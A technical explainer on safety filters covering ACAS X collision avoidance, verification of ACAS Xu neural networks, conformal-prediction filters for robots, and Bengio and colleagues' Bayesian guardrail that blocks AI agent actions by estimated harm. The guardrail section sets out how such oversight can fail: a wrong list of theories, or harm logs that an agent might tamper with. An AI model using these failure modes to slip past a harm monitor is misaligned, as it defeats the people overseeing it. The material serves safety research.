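The cost of an advisory decides where the policy sits between false alarms and missed risks. In the small example, suppose that encounters begin two steps before the end, with the aircraft equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 levels apart in either direction (five starting positions in all). Changing the cost of an advisory gives four different policies:

| Cost of an advisory (collision = 1) | Best policy | Advisory steps per 100 encounters | Collisions per 100 encounters |
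|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.083 | Advise whenever the aircraft are within one level | 95 | 1.25 |
| 0.083 to 0.125 | The same, but wait at first if they are on the same level | 80 | 2.5 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Wait at first, then advise if they are within one level | 60 | 5 |
| Above 0.25 | Never advise | 0 | 20 |

Each move up the table prevents fewer collisions per additional advisory. The first 60 advisories prevent 15 collisions, or one for every 4 advisories. The next 20 prevent one for every 8, and the last 15 prevent one for every 12. The most cautious policy issues an advisory in 70 of 100 encounters, although only 20 would have ended in a collision without one.

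The chosen cost therefore sets how many additional advisories are acceptable to prevent one collision, and the right value cannot be calculated from the model. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month process in which the developers of ACAS X repeatedly simulated and adjusted the system. They also list the groups whose preferences matter, including regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations.

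A better model can improve both sides of the trade-off at once, as less sensor noise did for the monitor in the first section. Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early version of ACAS X with TCAS in simulation:

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions, relative to no system | 8.96% | 4.80% |
| Advisories when aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Advisories when aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
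| Advisories on approach to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Overall, the developers report 47% less collision risk and 40% fewer alerts than with TCAS. They also call this a 54% improvement in safety, but 54% is the share of TCAS's risk that remained. These figures come from the developers' own simulations of a 2012 version, so they don't measure how today's equipment performs.

The parallel-runway result illustrates the effect of an incomplete model. Aircraft on these approaches fly close together on purpose, but the model did not include the procedure, so ACAS X treated many normal landings as threats.

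### Why false alarms are a safety problem

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no collision risk. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system. An advisory helps only if the crew follows it, so distrust can cancel the benefit of a technical improvement.

To estimate how quickly ignored advisories raise the risk, suppose the risk figures in the table are for crews who follow every advisory, and a crew that ignores one faces the same risk as with no system. If crews ignored 10% of ACAS X advisories, the relative risk would rise from 4.8% to 0.9 × 4.8% + 10% = 14.3%. If they ignored 4.4%, ACAS X would be no safer than a TCAS that crews always obeyed.

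The FAA treats both kinds of error as safety failures but rates one as more serious. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) lists false resolution advisories as "Major" failures and missing or incorrect ones as "Hazardous/Severe-Major", the more serious class.

Limiting false alarms can also leave a crew without help. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's crew received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. TCAS worked as designed. Wagner (2026) explained to the US National Transportation Safety Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. The designers chose that limit partly to reduce nuisance alerts near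 the ground.

ACAS Xa has the same altitude limit for resolution advisories, so a better decision table makes no difference below that limit. In simulations of the accident, ACAS Xa gave its traffic alert 8 seconds earlier than TCAS. When investigators lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Wagner's figures don't show how many extra false alarms the lower limit would cause at busy airports. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a US House bill that would require the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible.

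### Proving that an advisory is safe

Simulation can estimate risk, but it can't show that a rare failure never happens. Katz and colleagues note that if one encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, a reliable estimate needs billions of simulated encounters. Researchers can search for failures more efficiently with methods such as *adaptive stress testing*, which uses a learning program to find the most likely ways for the system to fail. But even a long search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

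Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, modelled encounters as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion (the flight paths) with separate decisions (the advisories). They assumed that the intruder flies straight and that the pilot follows the advisory with at least a certain acceleration. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which no flight path meeting these assumptions leads to a near mid-air collision, and checked the proof with theorem-proving software.

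Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). TCAS assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second every second. The aircraft then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the target speed, gaining 39 feet, and another 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining 61 of the 100 feet needed. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least 10.6 seconds away from coming within 500 feet horizontally.

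Jeannin and colleagues then compared their safe regions with the advice from a real version of ACAS X and found cases where the advice conflicted with the theorem. These conflicts can arise because the optimisation minimises an average penalty over a grid of states, whereas the proof also covers every point between those states and considers the worst flight path that follows the advice. A conflict doesn't always lead to a collision, since the system can strengthen or reverse its advisory a second later. The team's later work took such corrections into account.

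The proof's assumptions also exclude intruders that turn, climb or descend, as real ones do. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. It proves that a safe manoeuvre exists under certain conditions, but not that the ACAS X table will choose it.

### Proofs about neural networks

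ACAS Xu also gives horizontal advisories, which require a larger table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes a state with seven variables, including the distance and angle to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

An early prototype's table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. Each network scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The networks need their own safety proof because their outputs may differ from the table's.

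*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove properties of these networks directly. Each network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function that standard methods can check. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on-off patterns. To avoid trying them all, Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when the proof needs it.

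The team proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found that one network violates a property they had expected to hold. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should output either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it outputs a different advisory.

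These proofs assume that the networks compute with exact real numbers, but an aircraft computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result then gives 0 instead of 1. A proof that this calculation gives more than 0.5 would be correct for real numbers but wrong for the computer.

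Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors matter in practice. They took neural networks for which a verifier had proved that small changes to an input would not change the answer, and found inputs for which this was false. A proof about software on an aircraft therefore has to account for rounding in both the network and the verifier, for example by proving each property with a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error. The experiments were on image classifiers, so they don't show that any ACAS Xu proof is wrong.

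### Safe answers can still add up to a collision

Even with perfect arithmetic, a proof about the network's individual advisories doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart. Each advisory changes the flight path, which changes the network's next input, so safety depends on the whole loop.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the loop by working backwards. They divided the possible states into small cells, started with those where the aircraft collide, and computed which earlier cells could lead there. If the search had never reached a plausible starting position, the system would have been safe. It did reach one, so they made the cells smaller until they found a collision that also occurred in the original system without the cells.

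They did find such collisions, even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight. In one trajectory, the intruder approaches from almost directly behind. The networks advise a weak right turn for nine seconds and then a strong one. Meanwhile, the distance between the aircraft falls from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet in 11 seconds, with five seconds left until they lose vertical separation.

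This analysis assumed ideal sensors and aircraft, so neither noise nor a slow response can explain the collisions. Bak and Tran's result applies to a compressed early prototype, not to the ACAS Xu standard or ACAS Xa. Still, it shows that the properties proved with Reluplex were too limited to establish that the system would avoid collisions.

The 2026 paper on compression replaces neural networks with binary decision diagrams, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no tests that can store a finite table of decisions exactly. An exact copy would remove the errors of training a network to imitate the table. But any unsafe advice in the table would remain, and a proof that the aircraft stay apart would still need to cover the whole control loop.

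### Where ACAS X stands

RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) notes. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. Three and a half years later, according to Maggard, the FAA had certified no equipment under that standard, and no manufacturer had applied. European rules still required TCAS, but EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed to also allow ACAS Xa.

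ACAS Xa uses a decision table, so the results about neural networks don't apply to it directly. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes.

ACAS Xr was still in development in January 2026. In the accident simulations Wagner presented, fitting the helicopter with a development version cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half, without changing the jet's TCAS limits.

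The House bill would also direct the FAA to require ACAS Xa on more aircraft and set standards for ACAS Xr, according to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*. The House passed the bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. Victims' families objected that the technologies the bill relied on were "not market ready", CBS News reported in *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

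In November 2026, two leading senators announced a House-Senate compromise that would require airliners and other civilian aircraft to carry receivers that show pilots where nearby aircraft are, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill, and lawmakers were still negotiating the rules for military aircraft.

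## Safety filters calibrated on past data

For a simple distance sensor, engineers can often take a worst-case error margin from its specification. A neural network that estimates a robot's position from camera images has no such specification, so its worst-case error isn't known in advance. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the margin from recorded errors instead. It requires future errors to resemble the recorded ones, but they don't have to be small or follow a bell curve.

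### How 99 errors give a margin

Suppose an engineer wants a margin for the wall robot that covers the sensor's error 95% of the time. The engineer takes 99 readings, measures the true distance each time and records how much the reading exceeded it. The margin is the 95th smallest of these errors. If that error is 0.2 m, the robot treats every distance as 0.2 m shorter than measured.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general rule. With n recorded errors and a target miss rate of ε, where a miss is an error larger than the margin, the margin is the error with rank

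(n + 1) · (1 − ε), rounded up

In the example, that is 100 × 0.95 = 95. This works because the next error can be ranked together with the 99 recorded ones. If it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin.

The "equally likely" part assumes that the order of the errors carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability. If the 100 errors were shuffled, nobody could do better than guess which one came last. A sensor that gets worse with age breaks this assumption, because its latest error is probably one of the largest. The assumption still holds for a sensor that has always been bad, but the margin is larger.

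Guaranteeing a low failure rate requires a lot of data. The rank can't be higher than the number of errors, so a 5% target requires at least 19 errors, and a target of one in a billion requires about a billion.

A robot takes thousands of readings in a run, and neighbouring readings tend to have similar errors, so they are not exchangeable. One solution is to record only the largest error from each of 99 separate runs. If the runs are exchangeable, there is a 95% probability that no error in the next run will exceed the 95th smallest of those recorded errors.

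### What the 95% averages over

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one set, and the margin from that set may cover more or less than 95% of future errors. For independent errors, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this coverage, which here is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of engineers who followed the rule would get a margin that covers less than 95% of errors. About one in 40 would get a margin that covers less than 90%, and so misses errors at more than twice the intended rate.

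More data reduces this spread. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 enough for most purposes. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out the same problem with the guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control*.

The 95% is also an average over situations, as in the surgery example in the first section. If a robot takes 5% of its readings in the dark, the margin may cover none of the errors in those readings. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating separately for each group, which works if the engineer knows the groups in advance and has enough data for each. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the stated coverage in every situation.

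### How a filter changes its own data

A conformal margin can fail when its data were collected under a different policy, which is also why the filter in the first section left the safe set. Suppose a careful driver kept the wall robot at least 1 m from the wall during calibration, and the new filter lets it get as close as 0.2 m, where the sensor is less accurate. The 99 recorded errors don't represent the errors closer to the wall, so the exchangeability assumption doesn't hold.

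This happens at every change of policy, as *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out. Its remedy is to enlarge the margin in proportion to the change:

new margin = margin from the old policy's data + β · (largest change in the policy)

Here β is the most the error can grow per unit of change. If the new policy's commands differ from the old ones by at most 0.1 m/s, and β is 0.5 m per m/s, the margin grows from 0.2 to 0.25 m. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* uses a similar offset. Both methods need a value for β or something like it, so the engineer again assumes a bound rather than measuring one.

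*Conformal Policy Control* gives more weight to old data that the new policy would be more likely to produce. The method needs an initial policy that is already safe, and the weights can be hard to compute for systems with many variables.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Another approach is to update the margin after every step. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a rule that closely resembles the dial described in the first section:

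α(next) = α(now) + η · (ε − miss)

Here α is the working miss rate that the method uses to pick the margin from past errors, ε is the target miss rate, and "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. With a target of 5% and η at 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.475 percentage points and widens the margin. Each success raises α by 0.025 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. If α falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, so the next error can't exceed it.

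Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, for any sequence of errors,

|average miss rate − ε| ≤ (max(α(first), 1 − α(first)) + η) / (η · T)

With α starting at 5%, the right-hand side is 191/T:

| Steps | Highest average miss rate that the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.2% |

At 10 readings per second, 10,000 steps take about 17 minutes. The bound doesn't require exchangeability, so it still holds when the filter changes which states the robot visits.

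Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of share-price volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed method failed badly on shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one performed well on all 12 stocks. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so these results don't rule out several misses in a row.

### How a correct average can hide a fatal cluster

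A robot can crash during a few seconds of misses. Suppose the wall robot takes 10 readings per second, and for the first 3,800 readings its sensor never overstates the distance. The working miss rate climbs from 5% to 100%, and the margin is zero. Then fog makes the sensor overstate every distance by 0.5 m. Each miss lowers the working rate, but almost all the recorded errors are still zero, so the margin stays at zero for about 200 readings, or 20 seconds.

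At that point the robot has had about 200 misses in 4,000 readings, which matches the 5% target. But all of them came in the same 20 seconds, and with γ at 1 per second, a robot 3 m from the wall would hit it after 2 seconds. Raising η to 0.05 would shorten the cluster of misses to about 2 seconds, but the margin would swing more widely in normal operation.

A filter can also meet a long-run average target without being useful. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a correct average ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor an informative answer. A filter could use an infinite margin for 95% of steps and no margin for the other 5%, and its average error rate would never exceed the target by much.

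Some methods limit how many misses can occur close together. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) adjust the margin itself and prove a bound on misses for every window of time. With a 10% target and a step size of a tenth of the largest possible error, close to the setting they used, the bound allows at most 21 misses in any 100 steps, but up to 12 of them can occur in a row.

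*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a stricter rule that limits the total number of misses at every moment. A system can obey this rule by becoming more cautious when it nears the limit, but even a single permitted miss could cause a crash.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated motorway. The system switched from a fast driving policy to a safer one when its forecast plus the margin indicated that another car might get too close. They trained both policies at up to 30 m/s and then allowed speeds of up to 50 m/s. The fast policy alone lasted 13.3 seconds on average before a crash or the 40-second limit. The switching policy lasted 34.9 seconds but drove more slowly, averaging 25.3 m/s instead of 36.0 m/s. The guarantee covers errors in the forecast distance rather than crashes, and it requires a safe fallback, as the dial's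 guarantee does.

### Handing over to an imperfect backup

Many filters respond to a dangerous command by switching to a backup policy rather than correcting the command. If the backup policy is a learned neural network, it can also fail.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter of this kind called ACoFi. A neural network gives each proposed action a safety value, which is high if the robot should be able to stay clear of danger afterwards. After the next camera image, the filter recalculates the value and records how much too high the first one was. The adaptive rule turns these errors into a margin, and the backup takes over whenever the predicted value minus the margin is too low.

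ACoFi's guarantee limits the long-run share of steps on which the normal policy's action leads to a learned safety value below the threshold. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and state that ACoFi does not certify the backup policy as safe. It only determines when the backup is likely to be safer.

The team tested ACoFi on a simulated car with a 20% target and η at 0.05. In runs of about 600 steps, the safety value fell below the threshold on 15 to 20 steps without a filter, 1.2 to 4.8 with a fixed threshold, and 0 to 2.4 with ACoFi, depending on how much the team disturbed the car's speed and steering. If α also started at 20%, the guarantee would have allowed nearly 140 such steps, so it can't explain results this good.

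In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, the car's safety value was below the threshold for 140 of 1,000 steps with the fixed filter and 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from an average of 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed filter and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi. The tests counted low safety values rather than collisions, and those values came from the same network that the filter relied on.

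An earlier study counted actual failures. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, simulated a car that had to overtake a slower vehicle while another came towards it. The normal controller drove forward without avoiding either one. The team trained five networks that differed only in their random starting values, each with its own backup policy, and used 10,000 recorded states to set a conformal margin for each network with a 6% target. They then ran each filter 50 times and counted the runs in which the car hit another vehicle or left the road:

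| Filter | Margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | none | 46% |

The filter with the largest margin had the most violations, which Tabbara and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. During training, each backup had mostly taken over when the car was close to danger. With a large margin, it took over much earlier, in states that were rare in training, and sometimes steered the car into danger.

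Some made-up failure rates show how this can happen. Suppose that 46 of 100 runs would end in a crash without a filter. If the backup takes over only in those runs and fails in 4% of them, there are about 2 crashes. If it also takes over in the other 54 runs, where it is in unfamiliar states and fails 20% of the time, there are about 11 more, so false alarms cause most of the crashes. Handing over makes a run safer only if the backup is less likely to crash from that state than the normal controller.

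The rates of 22% and 2% correspond to 11 runs and 1 run out of 50. If the runs were independent, two equally safe filters would differ by at least this much about 0.4% of the time, though a gap this large is more likely between the best and worst of five filters. The cause of the gap is less certain, because the five filters had different networks and backups. The conformal margin measures how far a network overestimates its own backup, so a large margin might indicate a poor network rather than cause the crashes.

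Comparing different margins for the same network is a fairer test. When Tabbara and colleagues lowered the target miss rate, which makes a filter more cautious, violations did not fall steadily. They suggest that the unfamiliar states and the small number of trials are the likely reasons. The study gives good reason to doubt that a more cautious threshold is always safer, but it doesn't measure how much harm the extra caution did.

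Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five networks. The combined filter used the normal controller's action if any network predicted it was safe, and otherwise used the backup with the best predicted outcome. Violations fell to 4% when the filter chose a backup at every step, and to 6% when it kept the same one until the danger had passed. Neither version beat the best single network, but the designer didn't need to know in advance which network was best.

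Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may break exchangeability, so they add a second check on the finished filter. If the filter fails in k of N new runs, the average guarantee is that the next run will be safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). With 2 failures in 50 runs, this is 94%. The check avoids the problem of old data because the runs come from the filter the team intends to use. It assumes that future runs start from the same mix of situations as the test runs, and any change to the filter requires new runs.

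### Comparing predictions with what the camera sees

ACoFi measures error by comparing two safety values from the same network, so it can miss a mistake that affects both. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and suddenly moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps, its margin did not adjust, and the car hit an obstacle.

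Cao and Bansal's own filter uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next. The filter compares each prediction, in compressed form, with what the cameras then show. The adaptive rule turns the differences into a radius, and the filter finds the lowest safety value among the compressed states within that radius. If this value is too low, the backup takes over. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

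The team then tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted a rescue when the filter stopped the tomato from landing outside the bin in a replay of a failed throw.

All four filters rescued many of the throws in familiar conditions. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and a filter with a fixed threshold prevented few failures, while the new filter and UNISafe, an older filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, prevented most. When the camera images were 10 steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters made half as many rescues as the new one. The arm followed recorded commands, so these tests don't show how a controller would continue after the filter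 intervened.

In a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, the team also changed the timing of the world model and delayed its images. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these changes, but it often stalled before finishing. The new filter completed the task most often and had far fewer failures than ACoFi.

Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They prove only a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, and the bound is loose with the settings used for the real arm. With probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps, or 56% for a 10-second run. The bound also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which can be false if the calibration runs contain no examples of the backup taking over.

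## A Bayesian guardrail that blocks actions by estimated harm

Conformal filters need recorded errors from situations like the current one, but an AI agent that can write code or spend money will sometimes propose an action that has never been recorded. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail for such agents that uses theories about the world instead. Before each action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm under every theory that still fits the data reasonably well, and it blocks the action if the highest estimate is above a threshold C. A guardrail like this could be the checking component in "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that Bengio also helped to propose.

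### How the guardrail estimates harm

A theory here is a full probability model of what the agent might observe, including how likely each action is to cause harm. The guardrail first gives every theory a prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated probabilities are the posterior.

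Suppose an AI agent proposes to restart a server, and three theories give different risks of an outage:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 9% | 2% |
| Severe | 1% | 40% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.67%. A guardrail that used this average with C at 1% would allow the restart, even though the true risk might be 2% or 40%. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule that member. Following the most pessimistic member never understates the danger, but a single member with a far-fetched theory could then block everything.

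As a compromise, the guardrail uses the highest risk estimate from any plausible theory. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. In the example, an α of 0.5 keeps only the mild theory, so the estimated risk is 0.1%. An α of 0.05 adds the moderate theory and raises the estimate to 2%, and an α of 0.005 adds the severe theory and raises it to 40%.

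### What the paper proves

In the simplest case, the observations are independent and all follow the true theory. The paper assumes that this theory is on the guardrail's list, that its prior probability is above zero, and that no two theories on the list are identical. The true theory's posterior probability then approaches 1 as observations accumulate, so from some number N of observations onwards it is the most probable theory on the list.

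For this case the paper defines the cautious theory slightly differently, as the one with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. By definition, this product is at least as high as the true theory's, and after N observations the cautious theory's posterior probability is no higher than the true theory's. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as high as the true one, so the guardrail doesn't understate the danger. However, the theorem doesn't give a value for N, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee has taken effect.

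An agent's observations are rarely independent, because it chooses each action in light of what it has already seen. The α rule is designed for this case. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The reason is that 1 divided by this posterior does not grow on average, much like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. It follows that if

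α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays among the plausible ones. The highest harm estimate among those theories is then at least the true risk, for every action and at every time.

The lower the prior probability of the true theory, the lower α must be for this guarantee to hold. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million and δ is 5%, α has to be below one in 20 million. Many strange and pessimistic theories may pass a threshold that low.

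The paper also considers faulty records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the log records harm. Both theories fit the data equally well as long as the log is accurate. Once the log misses a harm, the theory about the log fits better, and the guardrail may then prevent recorded harm rather than actual harm. With a small enough α, both theories very probably remain plausible until the log first fails. If tampering with the log is itself a harm under the true theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

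### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Their bandit had 10 arms, each with 10 features that were either 0 or 1 and visible to the agent. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was how many of those features were 1 for that arm, and each actual reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

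If a reward exceeded a limit E, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which the team counted as a death. They set E to the expected value of the best arm's average reward. Pulling an arm with an average reward of E caused an explosion half the time, and pulling one with an average 1 point lower did so 15.9% of the time. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, so it tended to choose the dangerous ones. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

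There were 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each one was a theory with the same prior probability. The team ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail, including one that cheated by using the true theory:

| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Near zero when C was small, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
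| Posterior average | Zero when C was small, frequent when C was larger | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α near 0 | Few, even when C was larger | Low, because it rejected almost every arm |
| The same, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| The same, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, but it began to fall at C = 0.1 as agents died early |

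The guardrail designed for independent data behaved much like the one with α near 0, although its assumptions did not hold here.

A threshold of C = 0.1 is too loose even for the cheating guardrail, because a 10% risk at every step would kill the agent in 93% of 25-step episodes.

The proof is of little help in choosing α. The true theory's prior probability is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The agent earned little in the range where the guarantee is strong, because at least one of the many theories nearly always makes an arm look dangerous.

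With larger values of α, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk, because it uses only the few most probable theories, and those can easily be wrong early in an episode.

The experiment also met the proof's main assumption. The true list was always one of the 1,024 theories, and the prior matched how the team drew that list.

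### Becoming certain of the wrong theory

Suppose instead that none of the guardrail's theories is correct. An action causes harm 1% of the time, but the guardrail has only two theories, which put the rate at 0.1% and 5%. Each theory starts with a probability of 50%.

Each harmful outcome shifts the odds by a factor of 50 towards the 5% theory, and each harmless one shifts them by a factor of about 1.05 towards the 0.1% theory, so about 78 harmless outcomes cancel one harmful one. If the true rate is 1%, there are on average 99 harmless outcomes for every harmful one, so in the long run the odds end up favouring the 0.1% theory.

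A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how fast this happens. For a true rate p and a theory's rate q, it is

D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average evidence that each observation provides against the theory, compared with the truth. It is 0.0141 for the 0.1% theory and 0.0247 for the 5% theory, so each observation favours the 0.1% theory by 0.0107 on average. After 1,000 typical observations, including 10 harms, the odds in favour of the 0.1% theory over the 5% theory are e^10.67, or about 43,000 to 1.

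With C at 0.5%, the guardrail now allows the action, although the true risk is twice the limit. It still allows the action if it uses the cautious estimate. With these priors and δ at 5%, α can be 0.02, but the 5% theory's posterior probability is only about 0.00002, so it no longer counts as plausible.

In about one in five samples of 1,000 observations, at least 13 actions cause harm, and the evidence favours the 5% theory. With 10,000 observations, such samples are rare and the guardrail mistakenly allows the action in more than 99% of cases, so collecting more data makes the mistake more likely.

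*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a general version of this behaviour, in which the posterior concentrates near the available theories with the smallest divergence from the truth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence result changes in this way when the true theory is not on the list. But their harm bound is then no longer guaranteed, because the closest theory may assign a lower risk of harm than the true one does.

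The posterior may also never settle. In an example similar to one in the paper's appendix, a coin is fair, but the two theories put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%. An ordinary result of 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for the 60% theory. With more flips, the posterior will eventually favor the other theory just as strongly, and it will keep switching between them forever.

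In the harm example, a simple check would expose the mistake. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing 10 or more harms in 1,000 actions would be about one in nine million. The posterior doesn't show this because it only compares the theories with each other. Such checks are worth running, but *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) notes that they can show a model is wrong but not that it is right. They also need recorded harms, and an operator would want to avoid collecting those if the harm is severe.

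### Adding more theories

Whether a longer list of theories solves this problem depends on which theories are added. If the guardrail also has a theory with a rate of 1%, 1,000 typical observations favour it over the 0.1% theory by about 1.3 million to 1, and the guardrail blocks the action. But if the only added theory has a rate of 0.4%, the posterior concentrates on that theory, and the guardrail still allows the action.

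Wrong measurements can make the guardrail favour a wrong theory, even when another theory has the right rate. Suppose the true rate of harm is 1%, the log records only one harm in ten, and no theory allows for missing records. A typical log of 1,000 actions then contains one harm, which favours the 0.1% theory over the 1% theory by about 840 to 1.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that would consider any causal model someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which is about as broad as a list of models can be. The system would withhold an answer if it predicted an increase in harm above a threshold. They still assume that at least one model on the list is correct, and argue that this is reasonable because the list includes every known scientific model. Their safety result is relative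 to the posterior rather than the truth, and they leave open whether the posterior would reflect the relevant hazards.

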